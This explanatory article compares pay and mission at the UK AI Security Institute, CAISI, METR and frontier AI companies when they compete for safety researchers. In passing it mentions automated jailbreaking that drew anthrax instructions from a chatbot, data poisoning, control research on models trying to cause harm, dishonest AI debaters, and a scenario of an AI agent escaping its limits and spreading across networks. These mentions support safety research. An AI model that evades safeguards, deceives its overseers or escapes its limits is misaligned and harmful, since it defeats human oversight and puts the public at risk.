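# Whether public-interest missions can draw AI safety researchers away from industry pay

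## The researchers, their possible employers and the pay gap

AI safety researchers are scientists and engineers who study how to test AI systems, understand them and keep them from causing serious harm. Many could do much the same work for any of several employers. Frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable AI models, pay by far the most. Governments, nonprofit organisations and publicly funded laboratories compete for the same people with less money. They offer a public purpose, or mission, and working conditions such as access to unreleased models or the freedom to publish. Since 2023 some of them, most visibly the British government's AI Security Institute, have hired researchers from leading companies despite the lower pay. Officials, researchers and policy analysts disagree about how widely other employers can repeat that success. Much of the disagreement is about the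 pay gap, the difference between the total pay, including company shares, that a frontier company would offer a researcher and what a public or nonprofit employer would offer the same person.

### What the researchers do, and how many there are

The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement of September 2026 lists typical projects for a red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Staff write software that automatically attacks a chatbot's safeguards, build tests for spotting misuse spread over many separate conversations, and study data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves later. Research scientists choose the questions and design the experiments, and research engineers build the systems that run them at scale, though people can move between the two roles. The New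 York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax.

Other safety work is closer to mathematics. The AI Security Institute's alignment team looks for ways to stop models from trying to cause harm of their own accord. In its *Research Manager* (2025) advertisement, the institute sought someone to lead complexity theorists and game theorists as well as machine learning scientists.

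Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers. The latest count comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who calls it a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's total as about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI accounts for around 200 of them and xAI for two or three. The count has no stated definition of safety work, so it could be well off in either direction. The whole technical field, including universities and nonprofits, probably numbers in the high hundreds or somewhat more.

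Those are small numbers for a labour market. A public employer that wanted to hire twenty experienced people from the four companies would need about one in nineteen of everyone Olson counted. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and in 2022 founded METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Business Insider that her organisation can raise the funds it needs but is short of people. The Chinese financial site 金融界 summarised the interview in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports the same shortage among the outside auditors that several legislators want to oversee AI companies. Higher pay at one public employer would therefore do more to move researchers between employers than to increase their number, at least until more people finish training.

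### The employers

Frontier companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their safety staff work on their employer's models, often before release, and usually receive company shares as part of their pay.

Government institutes test models from outside the companies that build them. Britain's AI Security Institute (the UK institute, or AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to The New York Times, it had roughly 100 employees in May 2026 and £360 million of government backing, but no regulatory power. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department,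 and was to receive about $10 million in 2026. CAISI's technical staff evaluate American and foreign models and assess risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to NIST. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national research institute for data science and AI, also hires AI security specialists to work with government partners.

Nonprofits rely mainly on donations. METR, with 35 staff in Berkeley, California, is among the best known. It works with AI companies to evaluate their unreleased models. It accepts computing power from these companies but takes no money from them or their employees, so that its findings stay independent of their commercial aims.

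The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, among them Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley. Nearly all are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which means the government pays and sets the goals, while an outside organisation employs the staff and does the research. Most staff are therefore not federal employees, and federal salary scales do not apply to them, although separate rules on contractor pay do. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which proposes a new FFRDC at the Commerce Department, describes the existing AI work at Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley as aimed at scientific discovery. Testing frontier models would be a different kind of work for them.

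### How pay is made up

A company researcher typically receives a salary, equity (shares in the company or rights to them) and perhaps a yearly bonus. Equity vests, meaning the employee comes to own it gradually, commonly over four years. A grant of shares worth $800,000 on the day of the offer adds $200,000 a year to pay if it vests evenly over four years. An employee who leaves after two years keeps half the shares and forfeits the rest, whatever the shares are worth by then.

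That price can change greatly. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 reported that it could soon be $900 billion. That would be a 225-fold rise, but an early shareholder's gain would be smaller because the company has issued new shares since. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the UK institute, had backed Anthropic early and sold his stake after joining the government to avoid a conflict of interest. He called the choice "expensive". An offer letter from 2023 would not have shown how much giving up a stake would eventually cost. A person considering a government job is comparing a known salary with equity of uncertain value, which employees can now sometimes sell.

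Public employers cannot offer shares. In the United States, the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal staff, capped salaries at $195,200 in 2025. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* explains that agencies can add bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. Salary and bonuses together could not exceed $250,600, though OPM can lift that limit for posts it deems critical. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their technology shares.

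The UK's AI Security Institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the ordinary civil service salary, under special permission to hire outside the usual rules. Staff receive the allowance as part of their monthly pay and may spend it as they like, according to the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. However, the institute's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base salary.

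### Current pay, and how it has moved since 2023

AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* gives the UK institute's current pay scale. For CAISI, the closest match is NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a post of up to four years that spans NIST's ZP-IV and ZP-V pay bands. NIST's *AI Standards Architect* is in a lower band. Both NIST advertisements date from February 2026. METR's pay appears in a March advertisement for a research post, METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), and an August one for a security engineering post, METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security*. In June 2026, the Alan Turing Institute advertised for an offensive security researcher, who studies how attackers could use AI. It also advertised for a permanent researcher in fundamental AI (The Alan Turing Institute, 2026).

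| Employer and post | Pay a year | Made up of | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, Level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | base £40,850, allowance £24,150–£34,150 | advertised, AI Security Institute |
| UK institute, Level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | base £48,540, allowance £36,460–£46,460 | as above |
| UK institute, Level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | base £63,165, allowance £41,835–£51,835 | as above |
| UK institute, Level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | base £76,475, allowance £48,525–£58,525 | as above |
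| UK institute, Level 7 | £145,000 | base £76,475, allowance £68,525 | as above |
| Alan Turing Institute, offensive security researcher | £45,505–£51,465 | salary, two-year contract | advertised, The Alan Turing Institute |
| Alan Turing Institute, fundamental AI research | £96,000–£115,000 | salary, permanent post | advertised, The Alan Turing Institute |
| US federal ceiling, 2025 | $195,200 | salary; $250,600 with bonuses | legal limit, America First Policy Institute |
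| CAISI, member of technical staff | $121,785–$197,200 | salary | advertised, NIST |
| NIST, AI standards architect | $85,447–$187,093 | salary | advertised, NIST |
| METR, research | $285,548–$503,116 | salary, no equity | advertised, METR |
| METR, security engineering | $328,000–$579,000 | salary, no equity | advertised, METR |
| AI company, median software engineer | over $500,000 | total pay | estimate, America First Policy Institute |
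| AI company, new PhD | about $390,000 | total pay | estimate, Federation of American Scientists |
| AI company, senior researcher | about $976,000 or more | total pay | estimate, Federation of American Scientists |

The advertised figures come from the employer, but individual offers can fall outside the range. In another research advertisement, METR offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 and was open to paying "much higher" for exceptional people. METR is a well-funded nonprofit, and smaller groups may pay much less.

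The company figures are much less certain. The Federation of American Scientists said that new PhDs at AI companies frequently receive twice the pay cap that applies to most government workers, and that senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. The dollar amounts above apply those multiples to the 2025 cap of $195,200. The federation was arguing for a new laboratory outside the civil service, and a large pay gap helps that argument. America First Policy Institute, which wants new federal hiring powers, took its median from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports from employees, and that median covers software engineers in general. Neither source gives separate figures for safety researchers. Still, the two estimates are consistent, since the median engineer's pay falls between that of new PhDs and senior researchers. They are also consistent with the report in The New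 York Times that many of the UK institute's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages.

In Britain, the allowance for a Level 7 researcher in 2025 was larger than the base salary, at £76,230 against £68,770, according to AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. More than half of a top researcher's pay was therefore an exception to the civil service scale. By September 2026 the base was the larger part, at £74,605 against an allowance of £70,395. The base has since risen again and now exceeds the allowance at all five levels. The total at Level 7, however, has stayed at £145,000 since at least May 2025. Each rise in the base, presumably from ordinary civil service pay awards, has been matched by an equal cut in the allowance, so the researcher's cash pay has not changed while prices have risen. The only gain is in the pension, where the larger base is worth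 about £2,200 a year more to a Level 7 researcher than the 2025 base, at the current contribution rate.

The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* reported that the UK institute advertised salaries of £85,000 to £135,000 when it opened in 2023. The average civil servant in London then earned about £39,000. The institute's top salary has since risen by £10,000, or a little over 7% in three years. The lowest has fallen to £65,000, probably because the institute has added more junior posts rather than cut anyone's pay. Even that is more than the Turing Institute offers an offensive security researcher, so the UK institute pays generously by the standards of British public research, but its salaries are falling further behind those at the companies.

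It is harder to say how fast the UK institute is losing ground, because frontier companies publish no comparable scale of total pay. The Stack recalled a 2018 New York Times report that OpenAI was already paying researchers more than $1 million. By 2025 Meta was reportedly offering as much as $1.5 billion to a single recruit, but that offer is a poor guide to what ordinary safety staff earn. METR's job advertisements are a better guide, because METR competes with the companies for the same people. In 2024 METR offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. The range for its research post in March 2026 starts 59% higher and ends 20% higher. The two posts are not identical, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that market pay rose several times as fast as the top of the UK institute's scale. Shares in the most successful companies rose even faster.

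### Income forgone

A worked example shows roughly what people give up by taking a tour of duty, a government job they expect to leave after a limited period. In the example, a new PhD and a senior researcher are each choosing between CAISI and a frontier company.

In government, the new PhD earns $120,579 and the senior researcher $195,200, the bottom and top of the range that NIST (2025) advertised for an AI research scientist. At a company, their total pay is $390,400 and $976,000, based on the Federation of American Scientists' multiples. Those totals do not separate cash from equity, so the example uses METR's research pay range of March 2026 for the cash part, $285,548 for the new PhD and $503,116 for the senior researcher, and treats the rest as equity. It uses METR's range because 金融界 describes METR's pay as close to the companies' but without shares. The example assumes that pay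 stays flat and that shares keep the value they had on the day of the offer, and it ignores tax, pensions and investment returns.

If equity is included, the new PhD then gives up $390,400 − $120,579 = $269,821 a year, and the senior researcher gives up $976,000 − $195,200 = $780,800. Without equity, they give up $164,969 and $307,916 a year, respectively.

| | Two years, without equity | Two years, with equity | Five years, without equity | Five years, with equity |
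|---|---|---|---|---|
| New PhD | $330,000 | $540,000 | $825,000 | $1.35 million |
| Senior researcher | $616,000 | $1.56 million | $1.54 million | $3.90 million |

The two researchers give up fairly similar shares of the company package, 69% for the new PhD and 80% for the senior researcher. In dollars, the senior researcher gives up nearly three times as much. Equity makes up about 60% of the senior researcher's loss and 39% of the new PhD's.

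The equity part is also the least certain, because nobody making the decision knows what the shares will be worth when they can be sold. If the senior researcher's shares would have tripled by then, the two-year loss rises from $1.56 million to about $3.5 million. If they would have halved, it falls to about $1.1 million.

It is reasonable to assume flat pay over two years, but not over five, especially at the start of a career. If the new PhD's pay would rise steadily to a senior package by the fifth year at a company, and to the federal maximum by the fifth year in government, the five-year loss is about $2.6 million, almost double the figure in the table. A two-year tour straight after a doctorate is by far the cheapest option in the example.

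Both people in the example are choosing between two new offers and own no shares yet. Someone already at a company can lose more by leaving, because unvested shares include any gains since the grant. For example, a researcher whose four-year grant was worth $200,000 a year when signed would give up $4 million by resigning after two years if the share price had risen tenfold. Such gains make it easy to understand how UK institute staff could have turned down multimillion-dollar packages, even those whose salaries were unremarkable.

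The pay gap is about the same for the UK institute. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, £145,000 is about $195,000, almost exactly the American federal ceiling, and the new PhD's starting salary at CAISI falls within the Level 4 range of £85,000 to £95,000. The comparison assumes the alternative is a job in San Francisco, and a London offer from the same company might be lower. A Level 7 pension contribution of about £22,000 narrows the gap slightly, though a company would contribute something too.

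On these assumptions, a researcher who chooses METR over a company earns the same salary and gives up only equity, worth about $105,000 a year for the new PhD and $473,000 for the senior researcher. The loss at a national laboratory would be different again, depending on what its contractor may pay. Each $50,000 a year above the federal ceiling would reduce the senior researcher's two-year loss of $1.56 million by only $100,000.

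## Whether a safety researcher does more good in public work or inside a company

Many AI safety researchers entered the field because they expect AI to cause serious harm unless someone prevents it, and they judge an employer partly by how much harm they could prevent there. Some think they would do more good in a government institute or a nonprofit, while others prefer a frontier company because they would work close to the models. Those who favour a company can take the larger salary and sincerely believe they are also taking the more useful job. A public employer has to convince them that they would do more good in public work before its mission can make up for any of the difference in pay.

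### The case for public work

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the UK institute in 2024. He began his case for the move, in *Why I joined AISI*, with the slow progress of safety research. He was hopeful that many safety methods would work given enough time, but he thought every existing method still had conceptual or experimental milestones to pass before anyone could rely on it. Researchers had known about many of the remaining problems for years, and AI was advancing faster than they were solving them.

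If safety research needs more time than it is likely to get, someone has to help companies avoid the riskiest steps in the meantime. Irving thought that most people at the companies meant well but that the market constantly pushed them to put speed before caution. Governments could help the companies coordinate on something safer, but only if officials understood the risks, and they need technical people working beside them to do that.

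Irving thought every part of AI safety was short of staff, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. He therefore expected to achieve more at the institute than on another company team. He discussed the choice with many people, and all but one agreed with him. That is weak evidence, since he chose whom to ask and did not say who they were. He was also recruiting, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply.

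Irving's remaining reason was that safety work in a company also speeds up AI. A method that makes a model do what people want makes it a better product, which attracts customers and investment. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The method has helped developers control their models, and it has arguably also sped up the whole field. Irving accepted that the safety benefits of company work outweigh the acceleration in many cases. But the trade-off made him uneasy, and he described it as a relief to do work that he was confident was good overall. This motive is partly separate from impact, because a researcher could think two jobs equally useful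 on average and still prefer the one that leaves less doubt.

Irving told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that company safety researchers are wrong "on the margin" to stay, and that many of them should join governments. The companies already have many safety researchers, so each additional one adds less. He thinks people miss this because they see themselves as the only person pursuing a particular project. If they left, he expects that colleagues would pick up part of the project, and that their general knowledge would help a government on a wide range of questions. But he also said that a mass departure from the companies would probably be bad, and he wrote in 2024 that it would be bad if every technical safety researcher worked close to policy.

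Suppose, as a rough model of diminishing returns, that each 1% increase in an employer's staff adds about the same amount of useful work. The four companies in Olson's count had about 373 safety staff, so one departure cuts that staff by 0.27%. The UK institute had roughly 100 employees, so one arrival adds 1%. The move does good overall unless an extra 1% at the companies is worth more than 3.7 times an extra 1% at the institute. If the two are worth the same, each move does good overall until about 136 people have left the companies, and any further move does more harm than good. The exact numbers mean little, but the calculation shows that Irving can consistently want many people to leave the companies without wanting everyone to leave.

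The calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, but companies may struggle to replace them. In its guide, 80,000 Hours rejects the common argument that someone else would do the work anyway, because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies are short of talent. The guide makes this point about harmful work, but it applies equally to useful work. If a departing safety researcher is hard to replace, the company loses more than Irving suggests.

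The value of working in government depends on what a researcher can do only there. Irving named working closely with policymakers and with national security officials, whose knowledge is essential for understanding some of the risks. He also found that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. When the UK institute presented its own research to a foreign government along with work by METR or Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests AI models, officials were much more receptive than they would have been to the nonprofits alone.

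Jade Leung took a big pay cut to leave OpenAI and become the UK institute's chief technology officer. She told Perrigo for a 2024 profile that a body that genuinely represents the public should decide how to govern AI, and that this has to happen outside the organisations developing it. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), she adds that only governments can really make such decisions legitimately. Other government insiders told TIME that democracies need the technical ability to examine advanced AI if they hope to influence what happens with it, which gives governments a reason to recruit researchers.

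Leung's argument holds however many safety researchers the companies employ, because a larger company team would be no more entitled to decide on the public's behalf. The argument also favours government over nonprofits such as METR, which is independent of the companies but unelected.

However, deciding what should be done has little value if the institute cannot act on it. TIME reported that the UK institute could not compel companies to do anything, that Britain had little jurisdiction over most of them, and that ministers had economic reasons not to antagonise them. The institute often kept its test results private and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them. TIME judged that, as of January 2025, the institute had yet to prove that its testing made AI systems safer.

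Irving has since given examples of influence on governments. In *Reflections on AISI*, published in May 2026, he recalls helping to word the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises by AI companies, within days of starting work. He adds that the institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model received wide attention in the British and other governments. Much of the institute's other influence happens out of public view, he writes, so applicants have to take it partly on trust.

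### The case for working inside a company

According to 80,000 Hours, a safety researcher inside a company may have stronger models to study, more computing power, better experimental tools, more information and stronger collaborators than one outside. Some company jobs also involve writing the rules for releasing new models and working directly with the people who will apply those rules.

The British government's experience supports the point about access. In 2023 it asked the leading companies for their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. TIME reports that the companies refused to consider it and that officials later conceded privately they should not have asked. The institute instead tested models through a chat interface, which was enough for many purposes. But Irving, by then its chief scientist, told TIME that ruling out dangerous behaviour with more confidence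 would take experiments that "can only be conducted at the labs" given the institute's access.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, argues more broadly that a company with leading models can reduce risk in ways nobody else can. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he says such a company can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can attract recruits by being responsible, which pressures competitors to become more responsible too. It can also tell the world how advanced models behave in tests and in ordinary use.

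Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in summer 2023, setting out what safety measures it would take as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies over the following year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. Governments were also pressing companies for safety commitments at the time, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed.

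Karnofsky answers the worry about speeding up AI by arguing that most of the acceleration would happen anyway. He would like AI to advance more slowly, but he thinks many people in the industry do not believe in the risks or do not care about them. He expects that if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, and the remaining companies would take up the investment and much of the talent. This is a good argument against a mass departure, which Irving also opposes, but it has much less bearing on whether one more researcher should move from a large company team to a small government one.

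Karnofsky also offers an analogy from animal welfare. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy persuaded companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, which was far easier than changing the law. Companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap and protests were bad publicity. By his rough estimate, they kept about half of the promises, perhaps more. He thinks AI companies could similarly adopt many cheap safety measures before any law requires them to. If so, Irving may put too much weight on government. But the campaigners did not work for the companies they persuaded, so the analogy supports outside pressure at least as well as it supports working inside a company. Karnofsky also sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy.

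He is open about his large financial stake in Anthropic through his marriage to its president and co-founder. He pointed out that neutrality is much of what a nonprofit can offer, and that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked. He therefore gave up less by joining Anthropic than most people would. He does not think everyone in AI safety should work there, and he praises the work of several outside organisations.

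*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a 2025 essay by Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects working inside a company much more firmly. Rogero starts from the claims that a frontier company's main output is more capable AI and that no company is on track to make such AI safe. He thinks applicants who plan to do safety research and refuse any other work badly misunderstand the companies' priorities and incentives. His conclusion is hard to avoid for anyone who shares his view that the companies' research is hastening human extinction, but someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or the companies' safety work is better, can accept his point about incentives and still take the job.

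The point about incentives has some support. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety posts to try out for other roles. It also reports that several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling very advanced AI, left in spring 2024 citing a lack of support. The company then dissolved the team. Better access to computing power is a central reason for working inside a company, but OpenAI reportedly did not give the team the 20% of its computing power that it had publicly promised.

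80,000 Hours also warns that people who work at AI companies may come to take the risks of AI less seriously because their colleagues do, and that high pay can keep them in a job after they think they should leave. It advises against joining mainly to influence a company's culture or decisions. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated", based partly on three surveys of people it considers experts and last substantially revised in August 2024. It thinks some company safety jobs are among the most useful anywhere, and lists the British and American government institutes among the best alternatives.

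### What companies do best and what they neglect

When Irving left Google DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed that most of the research he would have wanted to do fitted better inside a company, because of its scale and deeper access to models. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take".

He still thinks some work is easiest to do inside a company. Examples include research that needs reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at the full scale companies use, and research that needs complete "whitebox" access to the most capable models, meaning the ability to inspect and change their internal workings. He now says he was wrong to treat this part of the field as the important part. Company researchers tend to choose projects that use their advantages. Because of this, along with company culture and some groupthink,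 their safety work covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, which may not be enough.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the clearest gap is in theory. Companies do hardly any mathematical work on whether their safety methods would still function once models become more capable than the people supervising them. They keep running experiments because experiments have succeeded for many years, but experiments on today's models may miss problems that appear only in stronger ones. Irving accepts that the companies could be right, and wants the world to pursue both approaches. He has a stake in the answer, since he has left the institute to run a nonprofit that works on alignment theory.

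One of Irving's examples shows that some important research needs little equipment. Before she founded METR, Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know it. The hope was that honest debaters would usually win, so that people could one day use debates between AI systems to check answers they could not work out themselves. But a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, even when the honest debater could say that there was one. Irving says that nobody has a good solution to this problem, and that it could affect every method in which AI systems help to supervise other AI systems. Barnes did the work at a frontier company, but a university or government institute could have done it, because it needed only people and physics problems.

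Outsiders can also take some encouragement from research on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it. When the UK institute began to study it, no company had such defences, so the institute's researchers built simulated ones and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this kind. Irving does not say that the institute's work led them to do so, but its researchers were clearly able to work on the problem from outside before the companies had acted.

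Irving now gives two reasons for working at the institute: some of its work is valuable because it happens inside a government, and some because the institute is an independent research organisation full of talented people. Independence strengthens the case for leaving a company, but nonprofits can offer it too, often with higher pay than a government. Only government work offers closeness to officials and the authority of the state.

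### Companies recruit on mission too

A researcher with offers from Anthropic and the UK institute will hear from both that the work could help prevent a catastrophe. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's influence depends partly on the appeal of that mission, since a responsible company is supposed to attract people its competitors also want. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that managers and staff will speak enthusiastically about the good the company does. Most of them will be sincere, but companies tend to select people who believe in their decisions.

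The person a public employer wants to hire must therefore see its mission as stronger than the company's, by enough to make up for the pay gap. If both jobs seem equally useful, the senior researcher who would give up $1.56 million over two years at CAISI gets no extra impact in return. Only better working conditions could then justify the move, and many of those, including access to models, are better at the company. General appeals to public service are unlikely to change this. A more promising approach is to stress what a company cannot match, such as independence from commercial interests, work with national security staff and a direct route to the officials who make decisions.

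Company pay can also serve a public-interest mission because, as 80,000 Hours points out, well-paid staff can donate much of their income. If the senior researcher gave away the whole pay difference of $780,800 a year, it would cover about one and a half salaries at the top of METR's research range, ignoring tax and assuming the shares could be sold. METR takes no money from company employees, but other nonprofits might. Donations also help less where an organization has enough money but too few people, as METR does. In that case, a skilled researcher is worth more to the field than the salary of another one.

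The comparison also changes with the companies' behaviour. When safety staff resigned from OpenAI in 2024, rival employers' missions became more attractive to their former colleagues, even though those employers had done nothing. Conversely, staying at a company becomes easier to justify when it adopts a serious safety measure or publishes an unflattering finding about its own model.

Younger researchers can also plan to work at a company first and do public work later. 80,000 Hours considers company experience among the best preparation for a career in AI safety, especially near the start. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* mentions that a company job could hurt someone's chances in government, but adds that many former company employees move there anyway. Money is probably the larger obstacle, since by then a researcher may hold unvested shares worth millions. Irving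 recommends the opposite order, writing that few places offer people early in their careers as good a combination of public mission, advanced technical work and mentoring as the UK institute.

Irving most wants to move senior researchers, but they are harder to persuade. He told 80,000 Hours that the institute finds it much easier to hire talented junior staff. His scarcity argument is strongest for experienced people, because so few of them work close to policy, but they also give up the most money by moving. Many will have spent years on a project that depends on their company's models, which makes it especially hard for them to believe that colleagues could carry on without them.

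## The case that pay, hiring rules and politics limit government recruitment

A researcher persuaded by a public mission must still get through the hiring process, accept the job's conditions and stay long enough to do some good. Several officials and policy groups that want the US government to employ more AI experts think it loses them at these later stages, and not only because of salaries. A person who resigns from a company immediately and permanently gives up unvested shares, while the public purpose comes later and depends on politicians who can cut the budget, change the work or end the appointment. Forfeiting $2 million in shares works out to $500,000 for each year of a four-year appointment, but $2 million for a single year if the job ends after one. On this view, the mission cannot make up for the terms because the government cannot promise that the mission will last.

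The people who make parts of this argument blame different obstacles, so they propose different remedies.

### Remedies for the pay and hiring problem

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, emphasized pay when he testified to the House science committee in July 2026. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he said that government recruiting is generally difficult, and harder still for people who can test AI models, because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to have the resources to bring talented people in for "tours of duty". Under that plan, most recruits would return to industry, so the government would have to compete for only a year or two of someone's career, but CAISI would need a steady supply of replacements.

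The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, blames the government's recruitment problems on slow procedures, divestment rules and the low prestige of federal work, as well as pay. It says many top AI researchers choose an employer for its ideology, mission and "startup" environment, but few expect to find these in a federal agency.

The institute wants Congress to help fund the U.S. Tech Force, a programme that the Office of Personnel Management announced in December 2025. The programme is meant to place cohorts of 1,000 fellows in technical federal jobs for one or two years. The institute suggests spending $50 million to cover a third of each fellow's salary, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, or about 35 per place. Expressing interest required no commitment, though,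 and probably very few of those people had an offer from a frontier company.

To recruit senior experts, the institute proposes letting each agency hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the usual procedures and above the usual pay range, as the Pentagon already can in other fields. It also proposes a part-time reserve whose members would keep their company jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year.

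The Institute for Law & AI develops the reserve idea much further in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, which draws on interviews with people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits. The paper focuses on national security crises, such as an AI agent escaping its limits and spreading across networks. The institute considers permanent staff important too, but argues that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much and that existing pay ceilings would probably make it impossible. It adds that people working at the frontier of the technology tend to have the most current knowledge. It therefore proposes a national reserve corps, whose members the government would vet in advance, train together and call in when a crisis began, with job protections similar to those of military reservists.

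The institute shows why the government could not arrange this at short notice. Even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and access to the most sensitive material can take more than a year. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow outside staff and share the cost of their pay, but it does not cover people from for-profit companies. Agencies can hire company staff as consultants, but only for work that regular employees do not already do.

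A reserve would suit an emergency better than CAISI's ordinary work of testing one new model after another. It would also depend on people employed by the companies whose models might have caused the crisis. The institute expects that companies may resist lending their experts just when they need them most. A reserve also leaves researchers in their company jobs, so it does little for anyone who, like Irving, wants more of them to leave.

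The Federation of American Scientists would instead move much of the work out of the civil service and into a new national laboratory. It agrees that pay and hiring rules hold CAISI back, but it thinks good researchers would accept less money for better working conditions. As evidence, it says many top industry researchers have been looking for university posts at drastically lower salaries to gain more research freedom, though it does not say how many. If the number is large, the civil service is a bigger obstacle than the pay gap.

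### The conditions of a CAISI appointment

CAISI already has direct-hire authority, one of the powers that reformers usually ask for. Agencies can use it for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, and NIST advertised its frontier assessment post under it in February 2026. Managers can choose any qualified applicant without ranking the others or giving preference to veterans. The America First Policy Institute points out that direct-hire authority makes it easier to select candidates but does not attract them.

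The other conditions are less inviting. A new employee has to pass a drug test and file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days, then another every year. NIST may also impose a one-year trial period, after which the employee loses the job unless officials certify in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Officials may consider the agency's needs as well as the person's performance, so an excellent researcher could lose the post because priorities had changed. Companies can dismiss people quickly too, but losing the job is a greater risk for someone who has just given up valuable shares to take it.

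The four-year limit on the appointment matters less, because it deters only people who want a permanent career in government. Applicants need a year of specialised experience, so a doctorate alone does not qualify them. This is a small obstacle for new PhDs, who give up the least by serving a few years, though their doctoral research would presumably count as experience.

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* adds that employees must be US citizens and normally work in person in Washington or San Francisco. (CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026.) The San Francisco office means some recruits don't have to move. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the citizenship rule excludes a significant portion of the AI experts in America. A higher salary or a stronger mission would not make them eligible.

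### CAISI's record since 2023

Despite these terms, including ordinary federal pay, the new American institute recruited at least one prominent researcher from the field and gained access to important models early on. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Elizabeth Kelly became its director the following February, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. In April 2024 Paul Christiano, who had led work on language model alignment at OpenAI, joined as head of AI safety. Under Kelly the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

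The US center for AI safety received only $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the center "tiny" and puts its budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. NIST describes the center's teams only as small, but the budget gives a rough upper limit on their size. The midpoint of the pay range that NIST advertised in February is about $159,500, and adding a third for benefits brings the cost of a technical post to roughly $213,000. At that cost, $10 million pays for about 47 people, or fewer after the center buys computing power. The center could have more staff if NIST lends it people paid from other budgets.

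The institute was still new when the government changed in January 2025. Kelly left in early February. Later that month, Axios (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, who are recent hires with weaker job protection. Probation typically lasts a year, and Fortune (2025) found that most of the institute's staff were still on it, so its recent recruiting had left it unusually exposed. Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris, to which the institute's staff had not been invited, that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Lawfare considered the cuts there less surprising than those elsewhere at NIST, because the Biden administration had created the institute to further its own approach of putting risk reduction ahead of rapid growth.

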